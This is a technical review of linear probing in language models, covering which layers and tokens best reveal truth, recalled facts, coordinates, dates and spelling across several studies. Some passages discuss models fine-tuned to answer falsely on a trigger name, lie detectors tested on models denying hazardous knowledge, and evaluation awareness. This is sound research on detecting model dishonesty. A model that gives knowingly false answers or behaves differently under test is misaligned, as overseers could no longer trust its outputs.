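The table in Cho et al. is weak evidence for their conclusion that the best layer moves earlier as models grow, so that trend is not a reliable way to choose where to probe a model too large to test at every layer. Across all eleven models, the rank correlation between model size and the depth of the best layer is −0.49, but without the three GPT-2 models it is +0.30. Among the eight newer models, the best layer is slightly later in the larger ones, if anything, and with so few models that could easily be chance.

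The best relative depth also doesn't shift steadily with size within a model family. From smallest to largest, the three Llama models peak at 0.56, 0.46 and 0.53, and the three Qwen models at 0.61, 0.75 and 0.69. All three GPT-2 models peak at the final layer, although the largest has six times as many parameters as the smallest. The overall trend comes entirely from the drop between GPT-2-Large (1.00) and Llama-3.2-1B (0.56), which are nearly the same size.

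These models differ in age and training. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Cho and colleagues note that every model they tested below one billion parameters is a base model, trained only to predict text, while every larger one was also trained to follow instructions. A shortage of layers cannot explain the late peak, because GPT-2-Large has 36 layers, while probe performance on Llama-3.2-1B stops rising by the ninth of 16. Perhaps the older models are still computing the answer in their last layers. Layer sweeps of the base and instruction-tuned versions of one recent model, along with some recent models below a billion parameters, would distinguish between these explanations.

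There is also the question of how precisely a sweep locates the best layer at all. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, swept three models whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits so that they would run on a small graphics card. The best linear probes lay at these relative depths:

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FEVER | Synthetic facts |
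|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Two of these models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, also appear in the larger table with the same dataset, TruthfulQA. The best depth for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.53 in one study and 0.41 in the other, and for Mistral-7B it is 0.75 in one and 0.50 in the other. The AUROCs differ by no more than about 0.02 between the studies, even though the best layers for Mistral-7B are eight apart. The compression and the choice of wrong answers may have contributed to the difference in depth, but the simplest explanation is that AUROC changes little across the layers near its peak.

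On synthetic facts, such as world capitals and chemical symbols, probes score close to 1.000 at many layers, and Aiersilan notes that this makes the location of the maximum arbitrary. The best layer is uncertain even on TruthfulQA, where each test used only 80 answers and an AUROC near 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03. Reporting a range of layers with scores close to the best is more honest than reporting a single layer.

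One difference does recur. In both studies Qwen models peak later than Llama models, so the family probably matters, whether through architecture or training.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, offer some support for a link with size. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before a false completion from the one before a true completion, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, and measured the angle between the two differences. The angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers and then dropped. In Llama-3.1-8B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral, the drop began around layer 9 and reached its lowest point near layer 15. In two models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, it began at layers 14 to 16 and ended at layers 20 to 25. But each of the four models comes from a different family, so again the effect of size can't be separated from that of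 family. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* does report a shift within families, but for a different property, how models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use.

### Early, middle and late peaks

In *DePass*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fitted logistic regression at every layer of six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with depth rather than peaking in the middle, and it often passed 90 percent in the middle-to-late layers. The two descriptions partly overlap, because a curve that climbs until relative depth 0.6 and then stays level fits either one, depending on whether one reports its maximum or its general shape.

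The remaining disagreement may come from which token each study read. The choice of model cannot explain it, since Llama-3.1-8B and two of the Qwen models appear in both this study and the sweep of eleven models. Hong and colleagues used prompts that can include a piece of information, ask a question and end in "The answer is:", and they read the last token. At that point the model is about to answer, so whatever it represents about the truth of the information bears directly on the next word. Cho and colleagues read the end of a finished answer, where truth has much less effect on what comes next. None of these studies swept the layers at both positions with the same questions, so this explanation is a conjecture.

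The evidence that the task matters is stronger. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) always probed Llama-3.1-8B at the full stop, but varied what the model has to do to tell whether a statement is true. For "The city of Paris is in France", probes were almost perfect from layer 4 of 32. For sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", truth became readable much later, and the AUROC was still about 0.65 at layer 12. Truth also became readable late for statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names, and it was less readable overall, with an AUROC of 0.82 at layer 25.

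A model has to work out the answer before a probe can read whether a stated answer is right, and arithmetic seems to happen in later layers than recalling a fact. When the list had only two cities, probes could read truth in layers as early as for simple facts. Poulis and colleagues suggest that in this case the model compares two separate facts instead of counting.

But an early peak may not be a peak in the readability of truth. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes trained on city statements scored close to 0 on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", labelling nearly every true one false and the reverse. To see how that happens, let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for one with it. Poulis and colleagues follow *Truth is Universal* in separating a general truth direction θ_G from a direction θ_P that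 reverses under negation:

h = c + t·θ_G + t·p·θ_P + noise

The product t·p is 1 for "Paris is in France" and also for "Paris is not in France", so θ_P amounts to a direction for whether the two names belong together. A mass-mean probe trained only on statements without "not" has weights proportional to θ_G + θ_P. In negated statements, the part of the activation that depends on truth is t·(θ_G − θ_P), and the probe's score on it is proportional to

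t·(‖θ_G‖² − ‖θ_P‖²)

If θ_P is longer than θ_G, the score has the wrong sign for every negated statement. At layer 7, θ_P accounted for 0.38 of the variance related to truth and θ_G for about 0.10. At layer 12 each accounted for about 0.33, and by the middle layers θ_G accounted for more than θ_P. The same probe design thus goes from reading association to reading something closer to truth within about ten layers, while its score on the original statements stays near 1.

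Fine-tuned models can produce an even earlier and more misleading peak. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained one copy of a model on correct answers and another on incorrect ones, then fitted probes to tell the two copies' activations apart. In four of five models, the AUROC reached 1.000 by the third layer. However, a probe can detect this kind of fine-tuning from the first layer (AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00) whatever the training data contain, and the probe's direction performed almost at chance on paraphrased questions. Further measurements suggested that this general effect of fine-tuning was largely separate from the difference between honest and dishonest training, but near-perfect scores in the first few layers were not enough to establish that.

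A layer that is good for one dataset can be bad for another even when the training data and model are the same. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained lie detectors on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths and tested them on four kinds of lie. Logistic regression gave these AUROCs:

| Kind of lie | Relative depth 0.20 | Relative depth 0.66 |
|---|---|---|
| About the model's own identity | 0.76 | 0.84 |
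| About knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Depth 0.66 is better for two of the four and much worse for the third. An AUROC of 0.14 is still informative, because reversing the labels would turn it into 0.86. Moustafa and colleagues also trained new probes within each dataset, on the tokens of a follow-up question about lying, and these scored between 0.75 and 1.00 at both depths, so the information was present at both. Depth changed how well a direction learned elsewhere fitted the new lies. A sweep scored only on statements like those in training cannot detect this, so the sweep should include at least one test set of a different kind, which for factual statements means negations.

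### Why readability can fall near the output

The final layers turn the activation into a prediction of the next token. After "Paris is in France." a text can continue in almost any way, and whether the statement was true hardly affects the first word of the next sentence. Training therefore does little to keep truth readable in the last layers at that point, and what they add to the residual stream can obscure it. In Mistral-7B, Cho and colleagues estimated that the activations varied in about 25 dimensions at layer 25 and in more than 80 over the last few layers. The best layer for reading truth came just before this expansion.

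A different problem arises when the model is about to say something false. To create this situation, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve datasets. The resulting 96 models were trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Given "25 + 13 = 48", the model should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob.

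They trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the model's output matches the correct answer, and tested them on Bob's. A probe could fit this training data equally well by reading the truth or the model's upcoming output. On the examples where Alice and Bob disagree, an AUROC of 1 means the probe follows the truth, and 0 means it follows Bob's answers. Probes on middle layers mostly followed the truth. On later layers the results became less predictable, and some probes followed the output.

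The algebra is the same as for negation. Suppose that the activation contains a truth direction θ_t and an output direction θ_o, and that o is 1 when the model is about to answer "True" and −1 otherwise:

h = c + t·θ_t + o·θ_o + noise

With Alice, o equals t and a mass-mean probe learns θ_t + θ_o. When Bob is wrong, o equals −t, and the probe's score becomes proportional to t·(‖θ_t‖² − ‖θ_o‖²). The probe then follows the truth as long as the truth direction θ_t is longer than the output direction θ_o, but θ_o probably grows towards the end of the model. A probe thus risks picking up association in early layers and output in late ones, so the middle layers are the safest place for a probe trained on ordinary statements.

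Truth can still be read from the late layers. When Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the last layer of Bob's own prompts with the correct answers as labels, the AUROC was 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's prompts. But a probe needed examples of the model being wrong to separate the truth from the output, and people lack those examples in practice.

To measure success, they placed each probe on a scale between the two extremes:

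recovered gap = (AUROC − AUROC_floor) / (AUROC_ceiling − AUROC_floor)

In the hardest test, probes trained on Alice's easiest questions had to predict the correct answers to Bob's hardest. A probe that follows Bob's answers scored 0.53 (the floor), and a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87 (the ceiling). The best method, logistic regression on pairs of prompts with opposite answers, scored 0.79 and recovered 75 percent of the gap between floor and ceiling. When the test did not move from easy to hard questions, the same method recovered 89 percent.

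These models may have been easy cases for a probe because Bob's errors follow simple rules, several of which, like the one for addition, seem to require computing the correct answer first. A probe would have less to read in a model that had learned not to compute the correct answer. The fine-tuning method is a weaker concern. Most of the models were fine-tuned with small additions to their weights, which could have changed the output and left earlier knowledge untouched, but changing all the weights only lowered the average recovered gap from 56 to 53 percent.

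Mallen and colleagues turned their finding into a way of choosing a layer that needs no examples of false output. Compute each layer's AUROC on held-out data of the training kind, and take the earliest layer whose advantage over guessing is at least 95 percent of the best layer's:

AUROC(ℓ) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC_max − 0.5)

If layer 16 has the best score, 0.95, the threshold is 0.9275. A layer 11 score of 0.93 would pass, so layer 11 would be chosen instead. It is slightly less accurate but farther from the output.

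The rule guards against only one of the two dangers, though. For the city statements in Llama-3.1-8B, where probes are almost perfect from layer 4, it would give a layer at which the probe classifies negated statements backwards. Computing the scores on a mixture of statements with and without "not" should prevent this. For arithmetic, the rule would give a much later layer, so one cannot reuse a layer number from one task on another.

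### Reading several layers at once

Combining several layers avoids having to bet on one. It can also reduce noise, but only if the layers make different errors. If k probe scores each have noise with variance σ², and the noise in any two of them has correlation ρ, their average has variance

σ²·(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Averaging five layers removes only 8 percent of the variance if the correlation is 0.9, but 56 percent if it is 0.3. Averaging five neighbouring layers is therefore likely to help little, while averaging layers spread across the model is likely to help more.

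Probe directions change with depth. Cho and colleagues compared the weights of probes at different layers and found three phases, with boundaries at relative depths of about 0.3 and 0.7. Probes in the first phase had an average similarity of 0.18 to those in later phases. The average similarity between probes within the same phase was 0.58 in the middle phase, where the weights gradually rotate, and 0.81 in the last. Poulis and colleagues saw a similar pattern for simple facts in Llama-3.1-8B, where early probes pointed in different directions and late ones resembled one another. The directions converged less for counting and arithmetic.

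Each layer therefore needs its own probe, since weights trained at layer 10 may not work well at layer 20. The rotation also suggests that distant layers could contribute different information, but two probes with different weights can still fail on the same statements, for instance because the model has not learned the facts.

Several layers can also show something that no single layer does, namely that they disagree. If a middle layer indicates that a claim is false and a late layer that the model is about to affirm it, the combination is suspicious. Mallen and colleagues built a detector on this idea. They collected the probe scores from all layers into one list x for each prompt, and used Alice's easy questions to estimate the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ. The detector then measures how unusual a new list is by its Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the scores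 normally vary together:

d = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

In an invented example, the scores from two layers each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Scores of 2 and 2 have a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the mean, while scores of 2 and −2 have a distance of 8.9, although neither score is unusual by itself.

The detector can be trained without examples of errors. With supervised probes, it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.95, and nearly 1 on most datasets where the model had learned to answer differently for Bob. It only flags that the model is processing a prompt in an unfamiliar way, and does not recover the correct answer.

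That unfamiliarity need not come from a false answer. The experiments used two names, one of which always appeared with errors. EleutherAI's *mad research update*, a follow-up to the study, reports that the detector did significantly worse when the data included additional random names, which a good probe should ignore.

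## Where recalled facts, places and dates become readable

Before a model can represent "Thessaloniki is in Greece" as true, it has to recall which country Thessaloniki is in. In the unfinished sentence "Thessaloniki is in the country of", the city's name probably consists of several tokens, and the whole name only becomes available at the last of them. Early and middle layers add facts about the city at that token, such as that it is Greek and a port. The country then has to reach the final token, "of", where the model produces its answer. Researchers worked out most of this account in 2022 and 2023 on models that are now old and small, mainly GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers).

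### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) corrupted a model's input and then restored one activation at a time to locate where the model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, save every activation.
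2. In the corrupted run, add random noise to the initial lists of numbers for the name, so that the model loses most of the information about the subject.
3. In the restored run, add the same noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the later layers continue from there.

The indirect effect of that activation is the probability it brings back:

indirect effect = P_restored("Seattle") − P_corrupted("Seattle")

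On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring late-layer activations at the last token of the prompt recovered the answer, as expected, because those activations already contain it. The new finding was that activations at the last token of the name also matter. Restoring just one of them, at layer 15 (relative depth 0.31), recovered 8.7 of the 18.5 percentage points lost.

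Meng and colleagues separated the effects of attention and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the small neural network in each layer, by restoring the outputs of only one of them across ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the end of the name, restoring MLP outputs had an effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where its effect centred on layer 32 (relative depth 0.67). The same two sites appeared in models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, but the layers with the largest effects varied by model.

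They then changed the weights of a single MLP so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. Such edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when they targeted the end of the name in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. This fits the tracing results but does not prove that the fact is stored only there, because Hase and colleagues (2023) later changed facts by editing layers that tracing had not identified.

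Causal tracing also doesn't measure readability, since an activation can restore the answer even if no linear probe could read the city from it.

### Three steps of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied when information reaches the last token. Only attention carries information between tokens, so they blocked the last token's attention to chosen words over a few neighbouring layers and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They used about 1,200 queries per model that the model answered correctly. Blocking the subject's name lowered the probability by up to 60 percent, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other words, which express the relation ("is in the country of"), lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives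 the relation before it receives the information about the subject.

They applied the model's own output step to the name's last activation to see what it contains by then, and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The attributes rate is the share of these tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, not counting common words. In GPT-2 XL it was 4 percent for the average of the name's initial token embeddings and close to 50 percent in the upper layers. Cancelling the output of ten early MLPs cut the rate by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30 percent. The output step works well only on activations from the last layers, so the rate may understate what the early layers contain.

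The last step is extraction. In 68 percent of the queries, at least one attention step added an update to the last token in which the top-scoring word was the answer. At that point, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average out of some 50,000 tokens in the subject's own activation. Attention therefore picks out one attribute among many rather than copying the most prominent one. The experiment found no such update in the remaining third of the queries, so the three-step account describes a common route but not the only one.

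### Reading a relation with a linear function

None of this establishes that a linear probe can read the country from the city's activation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested the question on 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J. Let s be the activation at the end of the name and F(s) the model's final activation at the last token. Many nonlinear layers lie between them, but for each relation one can try the approximation

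F(s) ≈ β·W·s + b

W is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each entry of the output changes when an entry of s changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight example subjects. They found that W underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another, so they multiplied W by the factor β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

The approximation amounts to one linear probe for every possible answer. The model scores an answer token t by multiplying its final activation with a fixed list of weights d_t. If we leave aside a normalisation step, the score becomes

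score_t = (β·Wᵀd_t)·s + d_t·b

The probe's weights, β·Wᵀd_t, come from the model's own computation. The probe is not trained on labels, so it cannot memorise them.

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which this function and the full model have the same top answer. It averaged 59 percent across relations, while a constant output (β = 0) matched the model 17 percent of the time. Faithfulness was 93 percent for adjective superlatives, 84 percent for capitals and 78 percent for the sport an athlete plays. For company chief executives, no linear method got above 6 percent at any layer, although GPT-J named dozens of them correctly. Most failures involved relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

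Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, with 87.5 percent for capitals and 7.5 percent for people's fathers. They attribute it largely to the subject. They measured how prominent each answer already was in the subject's activation, using only the neutral prompt "… is known for". Across 28 relations, prominence had a rank correlation with faithfulness of 0.74 in OLMo-3-7B and 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. A country's name readily evokes its capital, but few people are known for who their father is.

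For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they also combined the constant b from the linear function for "capital" with the subject term β·W·s from the one for "largest city". This gave the capital in 12 cases, the same number as when both parts came from "capital". The constant alone gave it in none. The subject thus provides information about both answers, and the relation selects one, much as in the three-step account.

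However, faithfulness is hard to compare between relations because it counts only the first token of the answer. When the relation was a person's university, OLMo's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a function that always outputs "University" would score 59 percent. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) also warns about default answers. Names can mislead too. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top-scoring words included "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel, so a probe would get the actor wrong even if it read the activation accurately.

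A trained probe might still succeed where the score is low, since the Jacobian describes only small changes around a few examples. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) call this approximation crude in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* and use a trained probe instead. They still find that linearity varies with the model and layer, and that changes in wording affect it to different degrees.

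For athletes' sports, faithfulness in GPT-J was high from layer 7 to layer 17 of 28 (relative depth 0.25 to 0.61) and then fell steeply. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that later layers erase the information in favour of predicting the next word. When they dropped the words "plays the sport of" from the prompt, so that the sport had to follow the name directly, faithfulness kept rising in later layers.

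A simpler explanation for the fall is that W measures how strongly the answer depends on the name's activation at a given layer. Once attention has moved the sport to the last token, changes to the name's activation in later layers can hardly affect the answer, so W becomes useless even if the sport is still present. A trained probe does not have this problem. The attributes rate supports this explanation, since it kept rising at the end of the name through the last layers.

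Reading at the subject's name can also recover a fact that the model's output contradicts. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated "The capital city of England is Oslo" twice and then began the sentence again. GPT-J's top answer was right on only 2 percent of 11,891 such prompts, but the linear function, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the right answer first on 54 percent. This shows that the model has stored the fact about England, but not that it represents the sentence about Oslo as false, which a truth probe has to detect.

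### Places and dates

Countries and sports are categories, but a linear probe can also predict a number, such as a latitude or a year. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran names of places, people and works, as well as newspaper headlines, through three Llama-2 and six Pythia models. At each layer they took the activation at the last token and fitted ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. They scored the predictions on names outside the training data with

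R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting the average. In every dataset, R² rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The table gives R² at relative depth 0.6, first for the linear probe and then for a nonlinear one with 256 hidden units.

| Dataset (number of names) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
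|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world (39,585) | 0.881 / 0.897 | 0.896 / 0.916 | 0.911 / 0.926 |
| Places in the US (29,997) | 0.799 / 0.819 | 0.825 / 0.824 | 0.864 / 0.869 |
| Places in New York City (19,838) | 0.219 / 0.204 | 0.237 / 0.230 | 0.359 / 0.312 |
| Historical figures, year of death (37,539) | 0.785 / 0.775 | 0.804 / 0.818 | 0.835 / 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books, release date (31,321) | 0.788 / 0.746 | 0.806 / 0.808 | 0.885 / 0.884 |
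| News headlines, publication date (28,389) | 0.564 / 0.467 | 0.645 / 0.656 | 0.746 / 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe never beat the linear one by more than 0.02 and sometimes did worse, so a weighted sum captures nearly everything the larger probe could find. Scores rose with model size on all six datasets. The Pythia models scored far below the Llama models, which size alone does not explain. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the gap comes from the training data, since Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

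The gain from size also depends on the measure. Gurnee and Tegmark computed a proximity error, which for each place is the share of other places whose predicted positions lie closer to its true location than its own prediction does. Guessing gives 0.5. For places in the world, the error was 0.071 with both the 7B and 70B models, even though the 70B model had a higher R². For headlines, the error fell from 0.258 with the 7B model to 0.182 with the 70B model.

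In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille (2026) fitted probes to the last layer of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models using the coordinates of 100 French cities, then tested them on 900 others. Precision tended to improve as models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models with 70 and 72 billion, which they could run only with weights compressed to 4 bits, did no better than uncompressed models with 7 or 14 billion. Comparing sizes without accounting for compression could therefore make readability seem to stop growing with size.

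Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking for the coordinates before giving the name made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy, but Decoupes and Guille found that asking where the city is consistently improved it. The choice of layer may explain the difference. A city's coordinates may stay readable in the middle layers whatever the prompt, but in the last layer only when the prompt makes them relevant.

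### Is a readable map a model of the world?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected that a correlation between activations and coordinates is not the same as a map. Texts mention Dallas and Austin together, and researchers had extracted rough geography from such word statistics long before large language models. Marcus also pointed out that the published map of the probe's predictions puts some North American cities in the Atlantic. Ernie Davis, a computer scientist, suggested to Marcus a way to test whether the model uses this map. If it does, its answers about the distance from a misplaced city to a correctly placed one should reflect the wrong position, but Davis bet that they would not.

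Some of the misplacement comes from the probe. Regression predictions tend to lie too close to the average, and for a well-calibrated linear probe, the expected distance from the average is about R² times the true distance. Suppose the average longitude is 5° east and R² is 0.91. New York, at 74° west, is 79 degrees from the average, but its expected prediction is only 72 degrees from it, at 67° west, which is in the ocean. This shift is about 600 kilometres, so it cannot account for cities placed thousands of miles from the coast. Davis also noted that the probe treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees rather than a circle, but the researchers chose that target, so it is weak evidence of how the model represents longitude.

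A more serious possibility is that the model represents only which country a place is in. A probe could then add up the country features, each weighted by its country's latitude, and the geography would come entirely from the labels. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by training probes without any places from one country at a time. With the 70B model, the proximity error for the held-out country rose from 0.071 to 0.164, still far better than guessing. The probes tended to put that country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong position. This is some evidence of real geometry, although features for regions that cross borders could produce the same result. The 7B model's error was about the same (0.170), so the larger model's higher R² did not come with noticeably better predictions for held-out countries.

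Interventions provide evidence that the model uses the information that probes read. In Llama-2-7B, Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model sentences about a song, a film and a book that ended in "was written in 19". Fixing the neuron at different values changed the predicted decade in all three cases. Setting a location neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in".

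So the model makes some use of features like those the probes read, at least for dates. But a neuron that shifts the predicted decade is much less than a map the model could use to work out distances. Following Davis's reasoning, one could test for such a map by moving a city's activation along the probe's longitude direction and checking whether the model's answers about distances change to match. The narrower result may be enough for reading beliefs, because a probe can recover where a model places Thessaloniki even if the model never calculates with the coordinates.

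### What a question adds

In the experiments so far, readable information could have been stored with the name or could have appeared because the prompt called for it. *Character Information in Language Models*, published in November 2026, separates these two possibilities for the spelling of words. It covers 16 models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To measure what is stored with a word, the study fits probes at the word itself in a neutral sentence, such as 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' It compares the results with those at the last token of a prompt that calls for spelling information, such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is'. Each score is the accuracy minus a floor, which is the best accuracy possible from simple properties of the word, such as its length and the set of letters it contains.

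Probes applied at a word to read its last letter beat the floor by 0.31 on average, and they beat it in all 16 models. About 73 percent of this advantage was already present in the initial embedding, before any layer had run. In contrast, the early MLPs mostly have to add the attributes of people and places. The stored spelling information did not grow reliably with model size. Some of the probes' advantage may reflect memorised tokens, because the test held out whole words, and a new word can end in the same token as a word in the training data.

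At the last token of the question, the signal had a bump at a relative depth of about 0.1. The bump was of similar height in models of every size, possibly because attention carries the spelling over from the neighbouring word. The signal rose again from 0.5 on, much further in larger models. In Qwen3-0.6B, the probe scored 0.26 above the floor at the answer position and 0.31 at the word. In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it scored 0.43 at the answer position and 0.34 at the word.

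The late signal was mostly specific to the property the prompt asked about. About 70 percent of the effect of asking for the last letter disappeared when the prompt asked something else about the word's characters. Probes found almost no stored information about the word's length (0.003 above the floor), but when the prompt gave three worked examples and then asked about length, probes at the answer position scored 0.38 above the floor.

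These are correlations from linear probes, and the study does not establish what produces the late signal. Larger models may compute more in response to the question, combine information from several tokens, or only rearrange existing information so that a weighted sum can read it. The effect of size also seems to differ from that for places and dates, where stored information became more readable in larger models. This is probably because common words appear often enough in training data for models of every size to learn their spelling, while a small model may never have learned the location of an obscure bridge in New York.

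### Choosing a token before choosing a layer

A stored attribute and the answer to a question can be most readable at different depths, and they are found at different tokens. The table lists the evidence on depth, but its rows come from different methods, so they give approximate regions rather than exact layers to probe.

| Measurement | Token | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of MLPs on recall, GPT-2 XL | End of the name | Centred on 0.35 |
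| Linear decoding of an athlete's sport, GPT-J | End of the name | 0.25 to 0.61 |
| Coordinates and dates, Llama-2 and Pythia | End of the name or headline | Rising to about 0.5, then level |
| Effect of attention on the answer, GPT-2 XL | Last token of the prompt | Centred on 0.67 |
| Spelling signal that grows with size, 16 models | Last token of the question | 0.5 and later |

A probe for what a model has stored about a person or place should be applied at the end of the name, and any layer from the middle up to the start of the final layers is a reasonable choice. A probe for the answer the model is about to give should be applied at the last token of the prompt, at a later layer. The truth of a complete statement is a third case, because the model must also compare the recalled attribute with the stated one. A coarse attribute such as the country may be available well before the middle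 layers, which would fit the finding that probes for simple city statements worked from layer 4 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Mixing up the two signals can create a false trend with size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at the answer position a small model has an early peak of 0.30 and a late one of 0.25, and that a large model has peaks of 0.30 and 0.45 at the same depths. Only the late signal has changed, but a sweep that reports just the best layer would put the representation at a relative depth of 0.1 in the small model and 0.7 in the large one, as if it had moved to later layers. Reporting the best score separately for the first quarter and the second half of the layers avoids this. Running the same probe at the name in a neutral sentence then shows how much of each score remains when no question is asked.

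## Comparing models of different sizes

If a probe scores 0.85 on a small model and 0.95 on a large one, size may explain the difference, but so may any other difference between the models or the tests. A fair comparison changes only the size. The models should come from one family, with the same design and training text, because results can differ between families for reasons other than size, as they did between Pythia and Llama-2 on places and dates. Every model should also get the same statements in the same prompt. Poulis and colleagues found that even a simple instruction to judge correctness changes the truth direction and how well it transfers.

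The probes should also be trained on the same number of labels, although this does not make fitting them equally hard. An activation has 4,096 entries in LLaMA-2-7B and 8,192 in LLaMA-2-70B, so the larger model's probe has twice as many weights to fit. Setting the penalty on large weights separately for each model, by the same procedure, reduces this disadvantage.

The comparison also needs to use the same rule for choosing a layer in every model, with the same number of candidate layers at the same relative depths. Testing every model at one fixed depth would favour the model whose beliefs happen to be easiest to read at that depth. A comparison of three models has only three data points on size, no matter how many statements the test contains.

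### Three sizes of LLaMA-2

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wanted to study how models represent truth separately from how much they know, so they wrote simple, uncontroversial statements that the models were very likely to understand. Their city statements cover only cities with more than 500,000 people, and each country appears about as often in false statements as in true ones, so the word "China" does not reveal whether a statement is true. Other sets contain translations of Spanish words, comparisons of numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, or pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or". In the "and" set, each half is true with probability 0.71, so about half of the combined statements are true. Marks and Tegmark also adapted three messier datasets from other researchers' work to test whether the results held outside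 these templates.

They chose the layer by activation patching, taking the last layer at which the end of the statement still strongly affected the model's answer (layer 15 in the 13B model). They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to see how two sets of statements were arranged, one of the form "x is larger than y" and the other "x is smaller than y". In the 7B model, statements clustered by surface features such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones in both sets, but in opposite directions. In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both sets.

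The 13B result would be expected if the model mainly represented which number is larger. The first number is larger in both "Seventy-two is larger than sixty-one", which is true, and "Seventy-two is smaller than sixty-one", which is false. A direction for that feature therefore points from false to true in the "larger than" set and from true to false in the "smaller than" set, whereas a direction for truth points the same way in both.

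A similar change occurs across the layers of the 13B model. City statements and their negations separate in opposite directions in early layers, then in perpendicular ones, and finally in the same direction. The two-direction model of negation reproduces this sequence. With a general truth direction θ_G and a direction θ_P that reverses under negation, the two sets separate along θ_G + θ_P and θ_G − θ_P. If θ_G and θ_P are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between these two directions is

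(‖θ_G‖² − ‖θ_P‖²) / (‖θ_G‖² + ‖θ_P‖²)

This value is close to −1 when θ_P is much longer, 0 when the lengths are equal, and close to 1 when θ_G is much longer. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models build up more abstract features as they process a statement, and that larger models reach a higher level of abstraction. So a difference between two models, each measured at one layer, could partly be a difference in how early the change happens. They report that their visual results did not depend on the exact layer within the middle of the model, but some alignments do depend on it, as the negated cities show.

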